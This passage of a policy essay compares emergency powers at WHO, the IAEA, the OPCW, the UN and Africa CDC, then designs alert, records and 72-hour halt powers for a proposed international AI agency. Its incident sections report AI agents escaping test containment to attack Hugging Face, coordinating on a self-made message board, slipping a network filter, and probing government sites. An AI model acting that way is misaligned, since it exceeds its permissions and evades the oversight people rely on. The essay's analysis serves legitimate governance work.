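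The pressure led to a Council vote within two days, on 8 December. Thirteen of the 15 members supported a draft resolution demanding a humanitarian ceasefire, the United Kingdom abstained, and the United States vetoed it. On 12 December the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, made the same demand by 153 votes to 10. Its resolution was not binding, and the fighting went on. The Council first demanded a ceasefire in late March 2024, when the United States abstained.

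The letter also weakened Guterres's standing with Israel. Al Jazeera's *UN secretary-general invokes Article 99 on Gaza* (2023) reports that Israel's ambassador, Gilad Erdan, called it "more proof" of his "bias against Israel". An agency head who must later negotiate aid deliveries with that government has reason to hesitate before taking a similar step.

The letter was of some use, because it made the United States block the ceasefire in a recorded vote. But a warning helps most when governments have not noticed a danger or can agree what to do about it, as they briefly could over the Congo. In September 2026, shortly before leaving office, Guterres was still complaining that the Security Council was paralyzed, according to Associated Press' *Preparing to leave office, with world beset by problems* (2026).

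### A second health alarm, in Africa

The African Union gave Africa CDC the power to declare a "public health emergency of continental security" in July 2022, after African governments had argued over it for weeks. The draft statute allowed a declaration "in consultation with relevant stakeholders". The African Union's *Report of the 4th Specialized Technical Committee* (2022) records that health ministers feared a structure parallel to the global one, and that 18 states asked for more time. The ministers then recommended requiring Africa CDC to get the approval of the states concerned and to consult WHO.

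WHO had lobbied to limit Africa CDC's emergency powers. *WHO makes push to limit Africa CDC's power* (Jerving, 2022) describes a briefing document in which WHO warned of confusion, duplicated roles and a "significant associated risk" for travel and trade. A WHO spokesperson said the agency did not oppose the power but wanted more discussion. One unnamed source called the intervention a "willful disruption" of the African Union's process. WHO was protecting its own authority, but its warnings may still have been valid.

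The African Union's Executive Council dropped both conditions. The final text requires only "close consultation" with affected states and, "as appropriate", with others, so an affected government can't veto a declaration, as is also the case at WHO. The statute doesn't define the emergency or set criteria for it. It gives the power to "Africa CDC" without naming an official, though in practice its Director General, Jean Kaseya, has made the declarations.

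Kaseya first used the power on 13 August 2024, in response to a new wave of mpox that had spread from the DRC to its neighbors. In his speech, published by Africa CDC, he said he had consulted at least 600 people, including ministers, vaccine makers, the African Union's president and WHO's Director-General. His expert group had to write its own definition of the emergency and drew up criteria in nine areas, including public fear and economic effects. A later group could presumably write different criteria.

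Tedros declared a PHEIC over the same outbreak on 14 August. Some observers think Kaseya pressured him into it, but Tedros had announced a week earlier that he would convene his Emergency Committee, so he was probably close to acting anyway. Kaseya signed an agreement for 200,000 vaccine doses on the day of his own declaration. He also promised "no interruption of movements of people and goods", though he had no authority to guarantee this. The two agencies produced a joint response plan the next month.

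The order was reversed over Ebola in May 2026. Africa CDC had warned of regional spread on 15 May (Africa CDC, *Ebola Response*, 2026), but Tedros declared WHO's emergency first, on 17 May, and Kaseya declared Africa CDC's the next day. Africa CDC had found US$2 million of its own for the response and set up a joint management team with WHO. In June the two agencies launched a six-month plan to raise US$518 million, according to WHO (2026). The announcement of the continental emergency cites Article 3(f) of the statute, on coordinating responses, although the power to declare is in Article 3(e). This seems to have drawn no objection.

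### Do two alarms check each other?

Africa CDC's power is a useful check on a WHO Director-General who wants to keep quiet about an African outbreak, who must now expect that Africa CDC may declare an emergency itself. If Africa CDC had had this power in 2019, it could have declared an emergency when Ebola reached Uganda and WHO's committee advised for the third time against declaring one.

Having two agencies that can declare an emergency does not guard against a false alarm. Neither WHO nor Africa CDC can cancel or suspend the other's declaration, and once one has raised the alarm, the other will find it awkward to say there is nothing to worry about. The two also draw on some of the same experts. Lucille Blumberg, who chaired WHO's Ebola committee in 2026, was on the list of Africa CDC's expert group that Kaseya read out in 2024. So was Dimie Ogoina, who chaired the WHO committee that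 met on mpox the next day. Africa has a limited number of leading specialists, so it makes sense for both agencies to consult them, but the overlap makes agreement between the two committees weaker evidence than it looks.

The confusion that WHO predicted has mostly not appeared at the start of emergencies, since WHO and Africa CDC made their declarations a day apart both times and the declarations led to joint plans. The risk of confusion was greater at the end. Tedros ended the second global mpox emergency in September 2025, while Africa CDC kept the continental one until January 2026. For about four months, a health minister in an affected country could cite Africa CDC to justify continued spending on mpox, or WHO to justify stopping it. Both agencies' positions were defensible, because a disease can remain a danger to Africa after the risk elsewhere has fallen. In February 2026, the African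 Union's heads of state praised both the continental declaration and its lifting, according to Africa CDC (2026), but neither required their approval.

The table compares the five bodies' powers as their rules stand, with the speed of actual cases where the rules set no deadline.

| Body | Who starts | Who can stop it | How fast | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO: health emergency | The Director-General | Nobody; an objecting state can only delay it | At once if the affected states agree; otherwise up to 48 hours of talks, then a committee meeting | WHO's duty to issue advice; the advice itself does not bind states |
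| IAEA: special inspection | The Director General, in practice | The state, by withholding agreement; the Board can then demand access | No deadline; 51 days from request to Security Council report over North Korea | The safeguards agreement; only the Security Council can impose sanctions on all countries |
| OPCW: challenge inspection | Any member state | 31 of the 41 Council members, within 12 hours | At least 12 hours' notice before arrival, then up to 108 hours before entry to the site | The state's duty to give access |
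| UN: Article 99 | The Secretary-General | Nobody can stop the letter; a permanent member can veto the response | The same day; a vote came two days later over Gaza | Nothing, unless the Security Council adopts a binding decision |
| Africa CDC: continental emergency | The Director General, in practice, after consulting affected states | Nobody | No deadline; three days after the first alert over Ebola in 2026 | The duty to consult affected states; no orders to governments |

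## What an AI emergency would ask of an agency head

No international agency can declare an AI emergency, inspect an AI company or order anyone to switch off a model. The UN Secretary-General could use Article 99 to bring an AI crisis before the Security Council, but the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, could each veto the Council's response. Governments gave no crisis role to the UN's two newer bodies that deal only with AI.

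### What the UN's AI bodies may do

The UN General Assembly's August 2025 resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, created both bodies and limited them to non-military matters. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. It publishes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, updates the Assembly up to twice a year and may write thematic briefs "as it deems necessary".

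The thematic briefs are the closest the resolution comes to an emergency function. The Panel could publish one within days of an accident, but its task is to assess existing research, and it has no right to demand a company's logs or test results. In July 2026 the Panel warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

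The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, meets once a year for up to two days. The first meeting, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew participants from nearly 170 states. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found very little in their statements about a forum that could keep AI from becoming a risk to peace or security. The second will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). If the technology outages of November 2026 had been an AI-driven attack, governments would have had to wait more than five months for the next session.

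Governments could give either body a crisis role when they review the UN's digital commitments in September 2027. This seems unlikely, since the chairs of the first Dialogue reported that views still differed on the "institutional forms of AI governance".

### Four candidate emergencies

An AI agency's founding treaty would need a definition of an emergency, as the Regulations have for a PHEIC. Four kinds of event are plausible candidates:

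- A model acts outside its developer's containment, the technical barriers that limit what it can reach. In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing its models' hacking skills when they got past those barriers and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to target it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.
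- Someone uses AI to attack infrastructure, such as a power grid or a payment system.
- Someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model and try to strip out its safeguards.
- A developer discovers that a model has a dangerous ability. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that its unreleased Astra models might have reached "Critical", the top level on its own scale, for cyberattacks. The company announced this 11 days later in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

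Stopping the model helps most in the first case. A halt order can't prevent the use of stolen weights, because the thief runs the copy on other machines. A theft of weights is also easier to miss than a theft of uranium, because the original stays in place and an inventory would show nothing missing. A dangerous ability is even harder to fit into an emergency procedure. It may not have harmed anyone yet, and because it doesn't go away as an outbreak does, it is unclear what would count as the end of the emergency.

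The head would also need a way to screen out most incidents. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 300 real-world cases in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. That count includes systems that lied or ignored instructions, so few can have been emergencies. Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels. Level 0 is normal operation, level 1 covers warning signs seen only in research, and level 2 includes isolated incidents with models in use. But the Hugging Face breach began in a research test and damaged another company's systems, so an agency that paid less attention to research could have missed the most serious case of the year.

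A threshold based on damage has the opposite fault of triggering action too late. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to fit Californian and European rules, defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The July breach fell far short of that. An agency head who had to wait for 50 deaths would act about as late as WHO did over Ebola in 2014. The PHEIC definition is based on risk to avoid such delays.

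### Minutes and hours

WHO's deadlines of 24 and 48 hours are fast for diplomacy, but an AI incident can be over before either has passed. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes a case at OpenAI on 20 September 2026. An agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) was training on a search exercise and was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

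The company's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to look into it three minutes later. Staff stopped the job after about two and a half hours. These times come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. The company also reports that a central control system can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, even if the researchers built no off switch into their program.

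So the slow part was deciding to stop, even though the staff had the logs and the authority to act. In August OpenAI had described a rule that staff are expected to pause an activity if monitoring raises an alert of the highest priority and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Either the September alert ranked lower or the staff missed their own limit by a wide margin.

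An agency head could not even consult the government concerned until someone at the company had notified the agency and its experts had understood the report. I don't see how any international official could be the one who first stops the system in a case like this. The head could still matter in the following days, when someone has to ask whether other companies have the same gap and whether it is safe to restart. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, called for emergency protocols a year before the Hugging Face breach.

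### The evidence is inside the companies

Any competent laboratory can test patients infected with a virus, but the evidence of an AI incident is mostly in the developer's own records, and outsiders learn of it when the developer chooses to tell them. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents, the earliest from October 2025. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) quotes Kai Chen, an OpenAI research lead, as saying that the industry has no framework with "explicit disclosure standards" and that the company was acting voluntarily.

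California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set legal deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The table compares these with WHO's deadline and OpenAI's own policy.

| Who reports | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| A government that has assessed a suspicious disease event | WHO | 24 hours |
| A large AI developer, from 1 January 2027 | New York State | 72 hours |
| An AI developer | California | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
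| OpenAI, under its own policy | The public | 6 business days if the case is ready to disclose, 12 after a minor investigation, longer for complex cases |

Counting from the incident on 20 September, New York's limit would have required a report by 23 September, while OpenAI's models were still idle. California's would have required one by 5 October, four days after the company ended its pause. The incident may not have counted as serious enough to report, since nobody was hurt. California's law counts a theft of model weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury, and by then the thief may have had the model for months.

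Neither state has to pass the reports to other countries. Unless the treaty required states to share them, an international agency head would depend on what governments volunteered.

Outsiders sometimes find signs of an AI incident. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI systems, said agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. A government has to answer when WHO asks about an unofficial report of an outbreak, but no international agency can require an AI company to reply to a report like Transluce's.

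### Orders that have to reach a company

WHO and the IAEA deal with governments, which then deal with hospitals, airlines and nuclear plants. An order to halt an AI model has to reach the company that runs it, and the obvious route is through the government of the country where the company is based. That route looked unpromising in September 2026. Condon reports that Donald Trump had just agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

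A direct appeal to the company might have worked better. OpenAI paused without an order, and its chief executive and the head of its rival Anthropic had both called for a slowdown. A company that stops alone loses ground to competitors, so a public recommendation to all the companies could make stopping easier for each. It would have the least effect on companies that did not believe there was a danger, although they most needed it.

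The length of the halt matters even more. OpenAI says its pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. According to a statement quoted by IANS, the company first stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. The public learned of the wider pause around 25 September. The models stayed idle until the company had checked that it had closed the gap, retested the system and added two independent layers of blocking. OpenAI set those conditions and judged whether it had met them.

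It was the company's second halt in three months. In August it had announced a two-week pause in one stage of training for its newest models, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figure. These pauses show that a leading developer can stop some of its most important work for about two weeks and then carry on. They are poor evidence of how it would fare in a six-month halt, when rivals in countries that ignored the order could overtake it and investors could lose patience. An agency head can risk being wrong about a one-day pause, but the decision becomes much more serious if the order stays in force for months.

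Halting a model for one day causes little disruption if it is still in training, but businesses notice within minutes when a model they use stops working. A halt order would have no effect on models whose developers have already published the weights, because anyone may be running a copy.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, so many large systems failed that people began to suspect a common cause. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) lists the failures. Microsoft's email and office services went down worldwide on 11 November. Two days later, a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security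 Agency all reported failures on 17 November.

*Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026), published the next day, raised the suspicion in its title that AI was causing the outages and reported panic buying. The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or caused by attackers. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI did not cause the outage. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

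Suppose an AI agency had existed, with a head who could declare emergencies on the WHO model. On 12 November, the second day, only Microsoft had failed. The outage was sudden and global, so the head could have called it extraordinary and a risk to other states. It would also easily have met the test of "potentially" requiring a coordinated response. There was no sign that AI was involved, but if the treaty let the head act on a possible role for AI, he could lawfully have declared an AI emergency even though the cause was a faulty network fix.

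Declaring an emergency on 18 November would have been a more tempting mistake, because the failures had come to look like a pattern. But nobody had better evidence of a cause, and a declaration would have given frightened shoppers an official reason to keep buying.

AI did play an indirect part by helping to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, which organizations were hurrying to repair. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that after such repairs some NSA systems did not "come back up", though the NSA itself spoke of routine maintenance. The useful advice would have been about how to install urgent repairs safely. Halting AI models would have restored none of the failed systems and would have taken tools away from the people looking for the next flaw.

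On the second day, then, the head could truthfully have said that a large outage was unexplained, that there was no evidence AI had caused it, and that the agency had asked Microsoft for its records. This would probably have been the right statement to make, and it is closer to the alert WHO sent governments on 5 January 2020 than to a determination.

The head would still have been relying on explanations from the organizations whose systems had failed. Those explanations are believable because they are specific, ordinary and different from one another. But a company whose own AI agent had caused an outage would also have good reason to call it a bug, and an agency without access to the logs could only repeat that claim, much as WHO repeated China's reassurances in January 2020. The head's wording would have mattered too. On 24 November, a person familiar with the matter told the Associated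 Press that a cyberattack had breached an unclassified CIA system. Nobody has tied that breach to the outages, but a head who had announced the week before that there were no attacks, rather than no evidence of any, would have had to explain that statement.

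## How an AI agency could act fast under limits

Governments have not agreed on an emergency procedure for AI, but researchers have drafted parts of one. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully sets out how several parties should coordinate a halt, what evidence they must keep and when the system may run again.

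### Published proposals

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model. The Director-General of the treaty's agency could tighten the caps at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The Council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto, so either could end the measure. The agency's technical body could also pause a training run for as long as it thought necessary. A general clause lets either country veto that body's decisions, so presumably either could cancel a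 pause too.

In *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, Christoph (2024) proposes that the chair of the Executive Council could order a shutdown if at least two deputy chairs agreed. The full Council would review the order within 48 hours. Two-thirds of the available members could also pass emergency measures, which the full Council would review within seven days. The emergency provisions do not specify what happens if a review ends without a decision.

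*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* proposes something more like a licensing rule. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would judge how close AI had come to escaping human control. Developers could keep building general models if they showed a regulator that the risk was below, say, 0.002% a year. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed earlier proposals and recommended a treaty of this kind.

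### Alert, records, halt

WHO's experts complained in January 2020 that they could only recommend declaring an emergency or not declaring one. An AI agency could avoid that problem by giving its head three separate powers, with stricter conditions on the stronger ones.

The head should be able to issue an alert alone, at any hour. It would state what the agency knew and did not know, and would not require anyone to act. WHO's alert of 5 January 2020 is a good model, and a similar one would have suited the second day of the November 2026 outages. Railway passenger alarms work in much the same way, as Perez explains. On current British trains the alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it only sends a message to the driver, who decides where to stop. Each alert should also give the time of the next update, because people who get no response may act on their own. At Holland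 Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, saw no response and climbed out onto the track.

The second power would be to order developers to preserve records and hand them over. In the July 2026 breach, according to Perez, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another set up their own message board, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face shut the intruders out but could not tell who had sent them. Four days passed before OpenAI recognized the agents as its own. In that time, an agency head could have warned the world but would not have known whom to halt. An order to every large developer to check its own tests might have found the source much sooner.

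*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) finds that the responsible organizations coordinated poorly in two AI agent incidents that year. It calls for a common definition of a reportable incident, a preserved record of the evidence and agreed terms for independent access to it. These terms need to be settled in advance, as Israeli and Jordanian emergency teams did when they wrote a joint procedure for earthquakes. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already sets reporting deadlines. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists them as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. An emergency order would have to require a first answer within hours, but it should keep the code's principle that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

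The third power would be a halt of at most 72 hours on one named model or activity. There is precedent for acting before anyone knows the cause. In March 2019, regulators in China, Europe and the United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX airliner within days of its second crash, on preliminary evidence. The American ban on deepwater drilling after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010 shows why a halt should be narrow. A judge blocked it as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. Two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Halting all AI training because one company's network filter had leaked would invite the same objection the judge raised.

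The order should also specify what must keep running. Perez gives the example of a freight train parked above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic in 2013. Firefighters dealing with a small fire shut down the locomotive that supplied the air brakes, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Similarly, cutting off a model that a hospital or power company relies on could do more damage than leaving it on for another hour.

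### Criteria and experts

The head would need criteria short enough to apply quickly, even at night. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft criteria that sort incidents into those that need international coordination, those that merit an alert and those to discard. Three kinds count as urgent before anyone has confirmed harm: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. The idea for this list comes from the diseases that governments must always report to WHO.

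Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten incidents. The criteria worked best on single, severe events. They were much harder to apply to harm that builds up slowly, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, because it crosses borders all the time and would trigger the alarm permanently. An emergency procedure should probably leave such harm to ordinary regulation. The team classified one case of an agent pursuing its own aims as loss of control but rated it only an alert, so even a short list of urgent events leaves room for disagreement.

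A halt should have to pass three further tests: the danger threatens other countries, stopping this particular system would reduce it, and no milder step would be enough. The second test would usually rule out halting a company's system after a thief had copied its weights. The head should answer each test in a sentence or two and publish the answers with the order. A form with a box for each test would have made it obvious in June 2019 that WHO's Ebola committee was considering whether a declaration would be useful, which was not one of the criteria.

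Experts would have to be on call, like the 24-hour response team that Christoph proposes. Governments should elect these experts, because an agency head who picks the advisers can pick agreeable ones. The agency should publish their interests before any emergency, which WHO failed to do in 2009. Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid in AI than in influenza, since many of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. Excluding everyone with a financial interest might leave nobody on duty who could read the logs. A more workable rule would exclude people with a stake in the company concerned or a direct rival, and require disclosure of all other interests.

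Five experts on duty could vote before the head stated a preference, and the agency would publish the count and any dissent. WHO's mpox committee took no vote in 2022, which allowed WHO to maintain that it had received no advice. The AI agency's head could overrule the vote with written reasons, or act without a vote if the experts did not answer within two hours. Tedros's Ebola declaration of May 2026 supports that exception, though he had much stronger evidence than an AI agency would usually have in the first hours.

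### An end date the head cannot move

The halt would lapse after 72 hours unless the agency's governing council of states voted to extend it. WHO's advice lasts three months at a time, far too long for an order that stops a business. The polio recommendations also show that an expiry clause is a weak limit if the official who issued a measure can keep renewing it. The council could extend a halt by up to 14 days at a time, roughly what OpenAI needed in September 2026 to close the gap and retest its system. Each extension should specify what the company must show before it can restart. Regulators set such conditions for the 737 MAX, requiring a software change, new training and other fixes before it returned to service.

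The head also should not be able to issue a new halt on the same facts. After the judge blocked the drilling ban, the Department of the Interior withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court ruled that this was not contempt, because the injunction covered only the first order. An AI treaty should therefore apply the 72-hour limit to each incident, however many orders the head signs.

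Perhaps within 90 days, reviewers chosen by the council would publish an account of the decision. Chan and Tedros each chose the people who led the reviews of their own conduct. The AI agency's reviewers should also examine serious incidents in which the head did nothing.

### If the council cannot agree

Council members may be absent, divided or unwilling to offend anyone, so the treaty has to specify what happens to a halt if they reach no decision.

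| Default | Who gains from deadlock | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| The halt ends unless the council approves it | The halted company and its government | The 30-day rule of Scher and colleagues |
| The halt continues unless the council stops it | The company's rivals, their governments, and a head who wants to prolong the halt | The chemical weapons inspection that only a three-quarters vote can stop |

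Both defaults have precedents. Perez quotes a London railway's rules from 1898, under which a driver who heard a warning charge explode on the track had to stop, then proceed cautiously, and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. That was sensible because stopping a train for a few minutes does little harm, but stopping a company for months does a great deal, and its competitors would have a strong reason to prolong the deadlock. If the United States and China each had a veto, either could keep the other's models switched off by refusing to vote, so neither is likely to sign such a treaty.

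If a halt ends by default, developers who expect no renewal can use the time to prepare a burst of work, as Finke (2026) points out about longer limits in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. A fixed end date also lets lobbyists time their pressure. These problems matter less for a 72-hour halt, but a company could still admit nothing and wait out the three days.

It may be best to switch the default after 72 hours. Until then, the halt would continue unless three-quarters of the council canceled it. After that, it would end unless a majority approved it. A deadlock would therefore keep the halt in place at first, when it cost the company little, and end it later, when it cost more. The majority should be of the votes cast, with no vetoes, as on the IAEA Board.

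### How sure the head needs to be

Suppose a halt causes a loss C whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a loss L if it is. If the danger is real with probability p, the halt prevents a loss of pL on average, so it is worthwhile when pL is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C/L.

As an illustration, suppose the loss L is $1 billion, which Gomez and colleagues give as the property-damage threshold in California's SB 53, and a halt costs $20 million a day. A one-day halt is then worth ordering if the chance of real danger exceeds 2%, a three-day halt if it exceeds 6%, and a 14-day halt if it exceeds 28%. At 50 days the cost equals the loss, so a longer halt would not be justified even if the danger were certain, unless it averted some further loss.

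Delay raises the threshold because some of the damage has already happened and a halt can no longer prevent it. If the loss that a halt can still prevent halves every 12 hours, the thresholds change as follows.

| Delay before the halt | One-day halt | Three-day halt | 14-day halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 6% | 28% |
| 12 hours | 4% | 12% | 56% |
| 24 hours | 8% | 24% | Never worthwhile |
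| 48 hours | 32% | 96% | Never worthwhile |

In an incident this fast, an agency head who spent 48 hours consulting the government concerned, as WHO's rules allow, would need to be almost certain before ordering a three-day halt.

But waiting can also bring better evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. Ordering a three-day halt immediately would avert $100 million in damage on average and cost $60 million, for a net gain of $40 million. If 12 hours of reading logs would settle the question, the head could wait and halt the system only if the danger were real. Halting at that point would gain $440 million, so the average gain from waiting would be 10% of that, or $44 million, which is slightly better. If the logs took 24 hours, the average gain from waiting would drop to $19 million, and halting immediately would be better. This difference is the main argument for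 an order that produces records within hours.

The chance of abuse also raises the threshold. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the halt results from political pressure or a report planted by a competitor, and that such a halt does $1 billion of further harm because governments stop trusting the agency. That adds $50 million to the expected cost and raises the threshold for an immediate three-day halt from 6% to 11%. Published votes and a short expiry would lower the threshold if they made abuse rarer or less harmful.

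The formula is easy to misuse because nobody can measure L. A head who believed that a model might cause a catastrophe could justify a halt on almost no evidence. At a probability of 0.002%, a three-day halt is worthwhile if the loss exceeds $3 trillion, and some people would put the loss much higher. The council should therefore agree in advance on rough values of L for each kind of incident. The probability will still be a guess, but the experts can write down their estimates before they vote.

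### An invented incident

A hypothetical company called Halden, based in a powerful country with a seat on a 15-member council, is testing AI agents that can break into computers.

- **Hour 0:** A hospital group in a small member state finds agents logging in with stolen passwords. It blocks them but cannot tell who runs them.
- **Hour 3:** The country's cybersecurity office informs the agency. The head issues an alert that the source is unknown and promises an update at hour 9.
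- **Hour 4:** The head orders every large developer to preserve its logs and report within six hours whether any of its agents has escaped a test.
- **Hour 10:** Every developer except Halden reports that none has. Halden replies that it is investigating and that its logs are trade secrets.
- **Hour 12:** Hospitals in two more countries find the same intruders, and network records point to computers that Halden rents. The experts vote four to one for a halt. The dissenter suspects that a thief is running a copy of the model.
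- **Hour 13:** The head orders Halden to suspend the test for 72 hours and publishes the vote and the reasons. On the assumptions in the table, a little under half the damage is still avoidable, so the head needs to be about 13% sure.
- **Hour 15:** Halden's government asks the council to cancel the halt. It needs 12 votes and gets five.
- **Hour 85:** The halt lapses unless a majority of the votes cast has extended it.

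The procedure first fails at hour 10, when Halden refuses to hand over its logs. The agency has no police, so it depends on Halden's government to enforce the order. The treaty could let the head count a refusal as evidence of danger, much as the railway rule treated silence. Perez also proposes emergency authority to stop systems at the infrastructure layer. The agency could then send an order to the company that rents out the computers, which might be in a more cooperative country.

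The plan fails more seriously if, at hour 15, Halden's government tells the company to ignore the halt. The order would still be lawful, but it would stop nothing. Finke describes a scheme in which countries would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and could halt it by withholding them, but plans for the worse case in which no such scheme exists. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues allows sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes to prevent superintelligence, but these would be far out of proportion to the theft of hospital passwords. The agency could still publish the evidence, and hospitals elsewhere could block traffic from Halden's computers.

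The third break would come at hour 3 if the head stayed silent, perhaps because Halden's government pays much of the agency's budget. If the head has not decided within three hours, the AI agency's duty experts, unlike WHO's, should be able to issue the alert and the records order themselves. The council could order a halt by majority vote, though this would be slower. Christoph's three-signature rule guards better against haste than against silence, because a chair who does nothing can block a shutdown unless two-thirds of the available members vote for it.

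### Objections

The strongest reason to distrust such an agency is that a government or company might capture it. A captured head could halt a rival's model just before its release. Under these rules, that would delay the release by only three days and lead to a published vote and a later review, so it would be a poor way to win a market. The power to demand records is more tempting to abuse, because logs can reveal how a company builds its models. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors review training code and data at the company's site but not take data away, though inspectors would still remember what they had read. A majority of states on the council is harder to control than one official, but there is no good remedy if the council itself is captured, because nobody could overrule it.

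Governments and companies can also act faster. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American developer, to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to comply. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, says Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards.

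No international agency would have been quicker, but the American order had none of the limits proposed here. The directive is unpublished, and the government disclosed no specific security finding. Anthropic argued that the weakness was narrow and already known. Customers abroad did not regain full access to Fable 5 until 1 July. An agency would be most useful after the first hours, or when a company's own government was unwilling to act, though in that second case it would also have the least power to enforce an order.

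In Perez's data, nobody stopped the system in about 80% of 1,213 incidents of AI harm. Where agents were involved and a stop had been possible, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop them, not the legal authority. A treaty that let an official halt AI systems would achieve little if nobody could switch them off. Developers should therefore have to keep their systems stoppable, as Perez also recommends, before governments argue about who may order a stop.

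WHO's heads waited too long to act over Ebola in 2014 and 2019, and probably over COVID-19, while the best-known charge of haste, over H1N1, was only partly fair. Procedures designed to restrain a hasty head could delay a timid one further. The design proposed here therefore puts no procedural barrier in front of an alert or a records order, and it requires a head who declines to act to explain why. A single long term, which the Independent Panel proposed for WHO, would remove one motive for caution. A head might still hesitate, so the experts need their own way to raise the alarm.

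Finally, governments may not agree to any of this in time. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, want an agency before one happens. If Chatham House is right, the text of the agency's emergency powers should be ready beforehand, because ministers who write it during a crisis are likely to leave out end dates. WHO's travel warnings had no end dates until two years after Brundtland improvised them.
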